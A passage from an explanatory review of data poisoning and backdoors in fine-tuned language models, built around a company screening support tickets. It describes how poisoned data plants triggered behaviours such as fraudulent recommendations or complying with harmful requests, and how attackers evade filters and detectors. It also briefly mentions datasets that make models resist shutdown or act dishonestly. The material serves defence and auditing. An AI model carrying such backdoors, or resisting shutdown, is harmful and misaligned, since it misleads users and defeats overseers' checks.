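The near match in the second row is partly luck, because g is a share of the trait, not of replies, and nobody fitted the constants to the data. The order of the rows and measurements inside the network are better evidence. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the activations moved slightly towards German on all prompts, with or without the name, while in a student trained on the mixture they moved several times further, but only on prompts with the name.

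The formula has no sharp threshold, but the real student went from 18% to nothing when the number of poisoned lists fell from 500 to 400. The formula also implies that poisoned data alone can never work, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller Google model, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

### How much poison it takes, and when the effect disappears

The minimum of about 500 poisoned lists depends on the batch size. With 100,500 lists and batches of 128, an average batch holds 0.64 poisoned lists. When Clarke and colleagues used batches of 64 or fewer, the student learned nothing in any run. Results were erratic near this threshold. Of three further runs with 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, one reached 30% and two stayed at zero. Adding more clean data to such a small dose weakened the poison again, so clean data strengthens this kind of poison only within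 a range.

The effect vanished when the researchers took the names out of all the examples, since nothing then distinguished the poisoned lists. It also vanished when they replaced every clean list with general instructions, but it only weakened when they replaced half of the clean lists. When they trained Gemma with plain gradient descent instead of the usual algorithm, AdamW, it never answered in German. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter did produce the backdoor, although it later disappeared in six of nine runs.

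The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century, again for one user name. After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to that name. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 72%. The true rates are probably lower, because an AI judge scored the answers and a manual check of Gemma's results found the judge lenient.

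A third experiment used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, with a system prompt that asked it to do so. Adding clean examples under an ordinary prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers under the original prompt from 7% to 16%. In a fourth experiment, examples of risky financial advice caused bad behaviour on their own, and adding clean data didn't strengthen the effect. The clean data removed the behaviour from ordinary prompts but not from prompts with the trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger could miss it.

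These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned examples showed the planted behaviour openly, so the model could learn it directly. Their Llama datasets also always contained equal numbers of poisoned requests with the trigger and refused requests without it, so they already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

Suppose the boiler company distrusts 5,000 tickets from one contractor, fine-tunes a test model on those alone and finds nothing wrong. The same tickets could still create a backdoor when mixed with the other 195,000, so the company should test a model trained on all 200,000. How likely this is with real tickets is unknown, because Clarke and colleagues built their own poisoned data and, apart from a small image classifier, used only two small models.

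### Topics as triggers, and poison in the reasoning

When the trigger is a topic, customers activate the planted behaviour by raising that topic, and a tester may have no odd phrase to look for.

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, planted such behaviour through *reasoning traces*, the intermediate steps that many models write before an answer. Developers often train on public collections of these traces. In a collection of 1,000 problems, the researchers altered the traces for ten organic chemistry problems to mention a fictional textbook. They left the questions and the correct final answers unchanged.

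They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on the whole collection. When asked to suggest resources for learning chemistry, the model recommended the invented book in 79% of its answers, but it never did so on other subjects. Traces on one subject could also affect answers on another. When the ten chemistry traces promoted a commercial privacy service instead, the model recommended that service in 69% of its answers about online privacy, although the collection contained no questions on privacy.

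Planting a false belief was harder than planting an advert. An incorrect account of a basic chemical concept appeared in 43% of relevant answers, and an exaggerated claim about online anonymity in 22%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that this is because false beliefs conflict with correct information from pretraining. If so, a company should worry more about false phone numbers and product recommendations, for which the base model has no conflicting information, than about false claims about well-known facts.

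Neither checking the final answers, which were correct, nor running benchmarks would have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned model solved 88% of problems in a standard mathematics test, up from 78% before fine-tuning. The gain came from training on good reasoning in general and was about the same without the poison, but a company that saw only the scores would have thought the dataset was good. A careful reader could have noticed a privacy service in a chemistry problem, but the traces often run to thousands of tokens and few people read them all. The automatic filters that the researchers tried also did poorly.

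This behaviour was more durable than the German backdoor. Three further rounds of training on clean reasoning data changed the attack success rate from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model, training on preferences between correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning lowered the rate from 60% to 51%, but the model's mathematics score also fell, from 64% to 51%. One possible reason is that neither dataset contradicted the planted recommendation, whereas the German questions with English answers directly contradicted that backdoor.

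### Poison at two stages of training

The boiler company trains on staff replies first and may train on customers' ratings later. In June 2026, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when both datasets contain poison (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*). The behaviour they planted was complying with harmful requests after a trigger.

The first stage of fine-tuning used 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%. A second stage of training on clean preference data then reduced the rate to almost zero, and the model looked repaired.

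Poisoning a small share of the second-stage data restored the behaviour. One version of that stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals in the first stage and 1% of the preference pairs in the second gave an attack success rate of 100%. When only the first stage was poisoned, the success rate after clean DPO was 0%, even with 4% of the refusals poisoned.

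The other version used a reward model and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. When combined with poisoning 2% of the first-stage data, the attack largely succeeded in the larger models but not in the smallest, which has 1.7 billion weights.

Sanderson and colleagues call the reassuring results from single stages the "single-attacker illusion". The name fits the PPO version better than the DPO version, because in DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs and nothing else already gave 93%, which is not a reassuring result. The comparison with the split attack is also rough, because it adds percentages of two different datasets.

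In all of these results, one attacker used the same trigger at both stages, although the paper describes them as a collaboration between attackers. When two attackers used different triggers without knowing of each other, the later one dominated, and in the PPO version neither had much effect. The experiments therefore show that one person with access to both datasets can achieve a stronger effect with less poisoned data, not that strangers' attacks add up by accident. At the boiler company, a contractor who edits replies and also has a few customer accounts would have that access. A test between the two stages could miss such an attack, so the company should test the assistant again after the last stage.

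### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The broadest comparison, a 2024 study called *Data Poisoning in LLMs* by Bowen, Murphy and others, covered 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data. The pretraining results of Souly and colleagues support this less directly. Their larger models needed no more poisoned documents than the smaller ones, although those documents made up a much smaller share of the larger models' training data.

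More recent results are mostly consistent with this. In the *Thought-Transfer* experiments, attack success rose with model size between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. The two smallest models also got worse at the benchmarks after the same training, so they had trouble learning from the good examples too. Larger models may be more vulnerable because they learn more from each example, including the bad ones. This would also fit the smallest model's resistance to PPO poisoning.

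None of these experiments used a model with more than 72 billion weights, apart from those on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than the much smaller Llama model to reach a high success rate on harmful requests. Souly and colleagues can't say whether size, the learning rate or OpenAI's training method caused the difference. An auditor can use this evidence to reject the idea that a larger base model is safer, but not to estimate how much more vulnerable it is.

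### Planted behaviour and general loss of quality

Poison can also make a model worse at everything, and this follows a different pattern. In September, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, reported on models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights that they had trained from scratch on text with varying amounts of gibberish or French mixed in. They compared each with a matching clean model by perplexity on clean text, where lower is better. If ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

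Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. Both grew with model size.

The exponent a determines how much removing some of the poison reduces the damage. If a filter cuts the poisoned share from 1% to 0.1%, the damage falls a hundredfold when a is 2, tenfold when a is 1, and only about threefold when a is 0.5. Simple theory predicts that a is 2, because a poisoned share of ε moves the weights a distance proportional to ε from their best possible values, and near those values the error rises with the square of that distance.

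Halder and colleagues prove that the exponents must be whole numbers under those smooth conditions, but the measured exponents weren't. They suggest this is because language contains many rare patterns that a model has only partly learned when training stops. They can derive fractional exponents exactly in a simplified regression, but the explanation is still a hypothesis for real language models.

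The effect on general quality depends on the poisoned share of the training data, and Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares than backdoor studies do. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the 13-billion-weight model were 0.00016% of its training tokens, so under a law of this kind they should hardly affect its general quality. A drop in quality is therefore a poor warning sign for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave their 6.9-billion-weight model a German backdoor and compared it with the clean original on seven standard tests. No score differed by more than about one percentage point.

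The results for their fine-tuned Llama model were even more misleading. On a test of easy science questions, the original model answered 95% correctly. After fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, it scored 50%, partly because it had stopped giving the letter of its chosen answer. The version with 100 poisoned examples in its training data scored 75%, so a company using this test to choose between the two fine-tuned models would have picked the one with the backdoor.

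## Screening training data for poison before training

A backdoor is hard to detect from benchmark scores, so the boiler company has good reason to look for poisoned tickets before it trains on them. Filters range from simple text searches to estimates of how each ticket would change the model.

### Rules and duplicate search

The simplest filters use only the text. A rule can flag every reply with a phone number that isn't on the approved list. Duplicate search finds replies that an attacker has pasted into many tickets. A program splits each ticket into short overlapping runs of words and reports pairs of tickets that share most of them. Since staff also paste standard replies, someone has to check who wrote each group of duplicates.

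A word-frequency filter compares how often each word occurs in the dataset and in a trusted reference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran one on a dataset whose trigger was an invented word. The filter flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. It found nothing in a dataset about Israeli food that other researchers had built to change a model's behaviour. An AI judge given a description of that attack found every poisoned example in it.

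Another simple rule is to drop the examples that a model predicts worst, on the theory that poison is harder to learn than ordinary text. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a test of this rule on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Dropping the worst-predicted half removed 48% of the poison, about as much as dropping a random half would. The poisoned examples were refusals, which the model could already write.

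### Classifiers and AI judges

A safety classifier scores each example for harmful content. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well various detectors ranked the unsafe examples above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. WildGuard, an open classifier, scored 0.83, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.27. A good classifier is worth running, but it can miss poison that contains no harmful content, such as a polite reply that gives a fraudster's phone number.

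Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on this kind of inconspicuous poison. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean mathematics examples. The poison taught the model to reveal other contributors' questions, although each example read like an ordinary exercise. An AI judge caught 4% of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than random selection would give. The best detector, which learns what normal text looks like, caught 39%, and 37% of its flags were correct, but only when it read the responses alone. It caught nothing when it read the instructions alone, and an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which to choose.

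Draganov and colleagues created poisoned data by instructing a teacher model to love a certain entity, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to general questions. They deleted every answer that hinted at the entity. They then told an AI judge the target and the method, but it still flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. The rate was low partly because they had already used the same AI model to remove the obvious cases, though a real attacker could do that too. After training on the examples the judge left, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 64% of answers about its favourites, compared with 80% when examples were deleted at random instead.

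### Outliers in a model's internal representations

Poisoned examples that look normal as text may still look unusual inside a model. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed the best-known test of this for image classifiers:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run each example xᵢ through the model and record the list of numbers in a late layer, R(xᵢ).
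3. Subtract the average list R̄ for all examples with the same label.
4. Find the direction v in which these centred lists vary most. In matrix terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred list per row.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
6. Delete the highest scorers, up to 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train again.

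For example, if each list has only two numbers and v = (0.6, 0.8), a centred list of (5, 5) scores (3 + 4)² = 49, while (1, −1) scores (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The method works when the model represents poisoned examples similarly to each other and far from the rest, because the data then vary strongly along the direction that separates the two groups. In one experiment, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 were enough to create a working backdoor. Removing the top-scoring images and retraining brought the error rate on images with the trigger to within one percentage point of a clean model's.

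Tran and colleagues also prove when the separation is sure to work. If ε is the poisoned share, σ² an upper limit on the variance in any direction, and d the distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups, it is enough that

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

To guarantee detection, the groups must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the tickets are poisoned, and about 69σ apart when 0.125% are (250 in 200,000). Poisoned tickets may still stand out at smaller distances, but a larger difference within the clean data can mask them. If a tenth of the tickets are in Welsh, v will probably separate Welsh from English, and the poisoned tickets will get ordinary scores. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) describes a partial remedy, which is to use the top ten directions instead of one. *TraceGuard* (2026) points out that attackers can respond by making poisoned representations resemble clean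 ones.

Support replies also have no class labels, so step 3 has to use one average for all of them. When Draganov and colleagues tried spectral signatures on the Reagan dataset, GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned on the filtered data named Reagan in 78% of answers, the same as after random deletion. However, they took the representations from a general embedding model, not one trained on the poisoned data, and that training is what makes the poison stand out.

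Newer filters examine each example's *gradient*, the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients of poisoned examples spread more evenly over different directions, so their filter, *GradSentry*, measures that spread. In their tests on a question-answering dataset with 10% poison, GradSentry found every poisoned example, but only 54–58% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. GraCeFul, an older filter that sorts gradients into clusters, raised almost no false alarms but missed about 11% of the poison. All the attacks taught the model to add the same misleading link, which makes them easier to detect than attacks that teach varied replies.

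### Influence estimates

An influence estimate answers a more direct question: how would the model's output change if a given example were added to the training data or removed from it? *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that the calculation avoids retraining by working out the effect of giving the example very slightly more weight. The auditor first chooses a behaviour, such as recommending the fraudulent repair firm, and computes its gradient g_b. With g_i for the gradient of training example i, the estimate is

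influence ≈ g_bᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

where H describes how the training error curves around the current weights. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. Without H, the formula simply measures whether the two gradients point the same way.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients and used only the last four blocks of a small model, which let them process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of a collection of unsafe responses, then fine-tuned three small models on the rest. In the Qwen model, the success rate of a standard jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat refusals) fell from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the 20% that an AI judge rated worst left it at 47.3%. The models mostly kept their abilities.

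These results seem to conflict with those of Jiao and colleagues, who found that classifiers did better than influence methods. When they added safe refusals to the clean data, LESS, a leading influence method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37 on their scale, because it mistook the refusals for the harmful answers they resembled. The score of WildGuard, a classifier, barely changed. The results probably differ because Jiao and colleagues planted openly unsafe examples, which a classifier can recognise, while Reddy and colleagues looked for harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. Nobody had planted those, so Reddy and colleagues' result is only indirect evidence about deliberate poisoning.

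For the boiler company, the main obstacle is g_b. An auditor who doesn't suspect the repair firm has no behaviour to trace.

### Rewriting the examples

The company could have a model reword all the tickets instead of choosing which ones to delete. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this in May in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each training example, their program retrieves the three most similar texts from a harmless collection. It gives these texts to a rewriting model as examples of safe phrasing, with instructions to remove anything malicious from the training example.

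The experiments covered five backdoor attacks, with triggers ranging from a single odd word to several phrases at once, on four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rewriting cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, or to 40.2% without the harmless texts. The best of the other defences, CleanGen, which filters a finished model's output, cut it to 49.0%. A success rate of 31% is still too high to justify releasing a model on its own.

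Half of the 800 examples in each of these datasets were poisoned, a far higher share than 250 in 200,000. A second experiment came closer to that ratio, with 5,000 examples, 2% of them openly harmful and without a trigger. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 72% of harmful requests after training on the original data, 73% after training on plainly paraphrased data, and 33% after training on the rewritten data.

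Rewriting adds little computing time. It took 1.13 minutes and lengthened the whole run from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, so at the same pace 200,000 tickets would take about five hours on one GPU. To check whether rewriting removes useful content, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean instruction dataset and trained models on both versions. Average scores on seven standard tests stayed level or rose slightly for all four models.

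Those tests wouldn't reveal a changed part number or a missing safety step in a repair reply. The rewriter also stopped after 256 tokens, which is too short for some instructions. The company could reject any rewrite that alters a number, but this rule would also preserve the fraudster's phone number. Subtler poison can also survive rewording. Draganov and colleagues paraphrased every answer in their pro-UK dataset, and GPT-4.1 still named the UK in 44% of answers, compared with 50% after random deletion. GPT-4.1 mini named it in 52% after paraphrasing, up from 36% after random deletion.

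### Why most flagged tickets are clean

Suppose 250 of the 200,000 tickets are poisoned, and that a filter catches 90% of them (its *recall*) while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean tickets (its *false positive rate*). Few of the filters above do this well on poison that is hard to spot.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | about 2,000 | about 197,750 | 199,750 |

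Only about one flagged ticket in ten is poisoned, because clean tickets outnumber poisoned ones by 799 to 1. Reading all the flagged tickets would take one person about 74 hours at two minutes each. An auditor can learn little from the number of flags alone, since an archive with no poison would produce about 2,000.

Published results can hide this problem because researchers usually test with far more poison. GradSentry wrongly flagged about 9% of clean examples, based on figures from Zhao and colleagues, but more than half of its flags were still correct with 10% of the data poisoned. At the same false positive rate, it would flag about 18,000 clean tickets to find the company's 250 poisoned ones.

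The company could delete everything flagged. Losing 1% of its clean tickets is acceptable unless they are mostly of one kind, such as all the tickets in Welsh. It could also require two filters to agree before flagging a ticket. If their errors were independent, two filters with these rates would together flag about 203 poisoned and 20 clean tickets, but they would miss 47 poisoned ones, compared with 25 for one filter. In practice, two filters that read the same text often make the same mistakes.

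### What 25 missed tickets could do

The remaining 25 tickets could still be enough for an attack to succeed, depending on the type of attack and the training settings. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments gives an attack success rate of about 65% for 25 poisoned examples in a dataset of this size, although they never tested a dataset this large. Twenty-five examples would be far too few for the hidden signals that Clarke and colleagues planted.

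Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. For that kind of attack, 25 poisoned tickets in almost 200,000 would probably do nothing. Zhao and colleagues also found no working backdoor in the models trained on the poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed in their question-answering dataset. But Furukawa and Oprea used only 50 poisoned examples to increase the share of other people's questions that they could extract almost word for word. That share rose from 2.4% to 8.8%, and they did not test a smaller number of examples.

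A filter tends to miss the most natural-looking poisoned examples, so the ones that get through aren't a random sample. Even so, filtering makes the attacker's work harder. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned tickets, an attacker who wants 250 to get through must submit about 2,500, and a contractor with 2,250 flagged tickets is easy to notice.

### When the harm lies in the combination

A filter that judges tickets one at a time can have excellent recall on bad tickets and still miss poisoning in which no single ticket is bad. For example, 300 replies might each correctly recommend a real part from the same supplier, but together teach the assistant to favour that supplier. Clean data can also strengthen poison, as the experiments with number lists showed, so a ticket's effect depends on the rest of the dataset. Providers' moderation of fine-tuning data has also missed harmful datasets.

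Reading the dataset as a whole helps somewhat. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the effect in 63% of trials and a frontier model in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a strong model to read batches of tickets and predict side effects is an inexpensive extra check, though an auditor won't have a short list of possible answers, as participants in the trials did.

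Developers also train on harmful data by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, which came to light after release.

### A trial fine-tune on the real mixture

Before the full run, the company should also train a trial model and test its behavior. The trial needs the same base model as the full run. *DataShield* (2026) reports that one popular instruction dataset severely weakened the safety of Qwen2.5 but had no obvious effect on Llama 3.

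The trial also needs the real mixture of data. A random tenth of the tickets would contain only about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones, and a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned tickets might not form. Training a small adapter on all 200,000 tickets is a better way to save money. If even that costs too much, a trial on a sample can still reveal effects that depend on the poisoned share, but a clean result is only weak evidence that there is no backdoor.

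The auditor then needs a comparison, because any fine-tuning changes a model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) notes that even normal data shifts a model's preferences a little, though much less than biased data does. A second adapter, trained on older tickets from trusted staff, shows how much change to expect. The auditor can ask both models the same questions, including open ones about which firms, parts and brands they recommend. A question about favourite presidents would have exposed the Reagan dataset after every filter had failed, but this method would still miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

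If the trial model recommends an unknown repair firm, the auditor can then use an influence estimate to rank the tickets by how strongly they push the model towards that recommendation. The company can remove the highest-ranked tickets and retrain to see whether the recommendation disappears. One retraining run can mislead, so *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes repeating each test 12 times with different starting weights and data orders.

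## Testing a fine-tuned model for hidden behaviour

Some poison may get past every filter, so the boiler company also has to test the finished assistant. If it fine-tuned a downloaded model, it has the tickets, the base model and the weights. If it bought the assistant from a supplier, it may only be able to send prompts and read the replies. Each row of the table assumes the access in the rows above it.

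| What the auditor has | What the auditor can add | What remains difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Ask open questions, or let an AI agent do the asking | Telling what fine-tuning changed from what the base model already did |
| The base model | Compare the two models' answers and token probabilities | Finding a difference that appears only with an unknown trigger |
| The weights | Search for triggers, read internal activations, train test copies | Knowing which behaviour to search for |
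| The training data | Train clean models for comparison, and trace bad behaviour to tickets | Being sure that the "clean" tickets are clean |

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose that one customer message in 100,000 happens to contain the trigger, and that the company tests its assistant on 5,000 real messages. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5,000 ≈ 4.9%

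The attacker knows the trigger and can type it at any time. A tester is more likely to activate a backdoor by accident if its trigger is a topic rather than a specific phrase. If one in 200 messages is about oil boilers and the backdoor responds to that topic, about 25 of 5,000 test messages will activate it, and the tester only has to notice the hidden behaviour.

Cleverer prompts may not expose hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models with bad habits, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. They also trained five matching models without the habits. They then tried ten known prompting tricks on every model and collected 100 answers per trick from each. The models with the hidden habits showed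 them no more often than the matching models did.

### Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base

A tester who has the base model can look for changes without knowing what to expect. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, published such a test in October. It looks for poison that a whole task activates, such as writing a verse or answering a complaint. It has five steps:

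1. List the tasks that an attacker might have targeted, with example prompts for each. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.
2. Let the base model begin an answer to each prompt, up to 64 tokens long. Feed the prompt and this text to both models, and record the probabilities that each gives to the next token at every position.
3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, average the result for each task, and keep the three tasks with the highest averages.
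4. For these three tasks, sample 90 answers from each model. Look for words and phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but appear in none of the base model's, and ignore words copied from the prompt.
5. Report poisoning if one such word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers on a task.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p stands for the fine-tuned model's probabilities, q for the base model's, and m for their average, (p + q)/2, then

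JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where each sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the result is 0 for identical probabilities and about 0.69 when the models have no likely token in common.

Suppose the text so far is "For this repair, call", and the base model gives "us" a probability of 0.9 and "them" 0.1. If the fine-tuned model reverses these probabilities, m is 0.5 for both words and the divergence is 0.37. If it gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the divergence is only 0.01. Suppose also that leaks are among the three tasks with the highest averages. If 63 of the 90 sampled replies about leaks name a repair firm that the base model never mentions, the share is 70% and the test reports poisoning. With 45 replies, the share is 50% and the test doesn't flag this firm's name, although half the customers with leaks would hear about the fraudster.

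Harmless fine-tuning also changes token probabilities, so step 3 alone can't identify poisoning. In 430 checks on clean models, the search for recurring content raised 96 false alarms without the comparison in step 4 and none with it.

These are four of the models that Sun and colleagues examined:

| Planted content | Answers that contain it | Most common new phrase | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
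| "Guatemala" in verses | 87% | "guatemala" (87%) | Poisoned |
| Any Central American country in verses | 52% | "shiny" (74%) | Poisoned |
| "Birds" in verses | 92% | "hello" (56%) | Clean, wrongly |
| Nothing | – | "make sure" (74%) | Poisoned, wrongly |

The test missed the birds because the base model also writes verses about birds. It caught the second model partly by luck, through a word that appeared in three of that model's ten poisoned training examples.

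### Results on 216 poisoned models

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 Llama and 108 Qwen models, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The test identified the right task in 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. In many of the misses, the attack was weak. Of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, the test identified the right task in 45.

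It also picked the wrong task in one Llama model and 20 Qwen models. In 19 of the Qwen models, it picked the same dialogue-summarising task, which was part of the clean training data and also caused a false alarm on a clean Qwen model. An auditor would have correctly called these models poisoned, but probably for the wrong reason.

False alarms on clean models were rare. The test flagged the same one of 30 clean models in each of three runs, and one or two of 48 others. The recurring false alarms came from harmless words that fine-tuning had introduced. The boiler company should expect more of them, because its name and its staff's usual sign-off may appear in almost every reply from the fine-tuned model and in none from the base model. Someone has to read the flagged phrases before accusing anybody.

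The test depends heavily on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the test classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It also did worse when the clean training data was more varied. It identified the poisoned task in eight of 12 models when the data covered 20 clean tasks, but in at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight. A support archive covers many kinds of request, so the company should probably use the ten-task shortlist, even though it wrongly flagged three of eight clean models in the main experiment.

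Access to the weights added little here. Comparing the models' internal states put the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, while comparing token probabilities did so for 73. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which many commercial interfaces return, worked as well as the full set.

### Attackers who know the test

Sun and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. In 12 models, they replaced the planted name with several alternatives that shared no words, and in half of those models they also added phrases that the base model often uses. This weakened the attacks so much that only two models still produced the planted content in 60% of answers. The test caught both, but two models are too few to show that it works against this kind of attacker.

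In an earlier, less reassuring trial, the researchers rotated the planted content through five aliases in three models. Two of the attacks stayed effective, and one of those escaped detection because its most common alias appeared in only 42% of the answers. A fraudster with five phone numbers could evade the boiler company's checks in the same way. The company could counter this by counting all numbers not on its approved list as the same item.

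### Finding prompts near the trigger

Test prompts that don't contain the trigger will miss a hidden behaviour, although prompts with a similar meaning to the trigger can sometimes reveal it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns what the suspect does with such prompts, but it has no examples of a rare hidden behaviour to learn from. The auditor then runs both models on a broad set of test prompts and reads the prompts on which the models differ most.

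One of their models quoted a villain from the Harry Potter books when a user expressed an obsession with the series. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter showed the largest disagreement. A group about obsessions with other fictional series also showed unusually large disagreement, so an auditor could have worked out the trigger from these related prompts. When the researchers trained the model to hide the disagreement, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48% or less, though they tried this on only one backdoor.

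The method worked on all eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion weights, but a few of the test groups were close to the triggers by design. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no neighbours in meaning, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect ordinary prompts to lead an auditor to it. Even when a trigger has a meaning, the model may respond only to prompts very close to it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes an adapter that learned to respond to one RFC, a type of numbered internet standard, and then responded to any RFC but not to standards from other bodies. A tester who tried one standard from each of the other bodies would have missed the backdoor.

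### Searching for the trigger itself

The largest test of trigger search is in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which released a collection of about 800 backdoored models in July. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Their backdoors are designed to make a model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, adopt a negative tone, or be negative about one named person. The researchers compared a token look-up with three gradient-based searches.

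A gradient search starts with a few arbitrary tokens. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacement would make a chosen response more likely, keeps the best one and repeats. These searches found strings that, like ordinary jailbreaks, make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it, but they never found a planted trigger.

The much simpler look-up adds each candidate token to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

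But Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list themselves, along with about 24,000 random tokens. They also inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, and scored the answers for the behaviour they had planted. The experiment shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger once it is on the list, which is much easier than finding one.

A real auditor would have to build the list of candidate triggers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 chosen at random would include a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time. Trying all 128,000 on 150 prompts would require 19 million answers for each position in the prompt, which takes a lot of computation but is possible for a small model. There are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers, too many to try.

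The boiler company still has its training data, an advantage that Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, it must occur in the poisoned tickets, so the company can search its tickets for candidates, starting with unusual phrases that recur with similar replies. This wouldn't work for a backdoor that came with the downloaded base model.

Even a complete list can mislead. In one Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the ranking was not evidence of a planted trigger. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring, inside the model, how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. Planted triggers usually weakened that link more than most other successful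 tokens did. They conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor, but that a model almost any token can derail is suspicious in itself.

Ordinary benchmarks were again poor at detecting the attacks. Average scores barely changed. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%, but they rose for some attacks and fell for others. A company without a matching clean model would have nothing to compare these scores with.

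### Recovering the trigger from memorised poison

Models memorise some of their training examples, which is a privacy problem but can help an auditor. Researchers at Microsoft turned this into a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so that it writes the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
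2. Collect the strings that recur in the output, since poisoned examples tend to leak more readily than clean ones.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger: the model mostly ignores the piece when it processes the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
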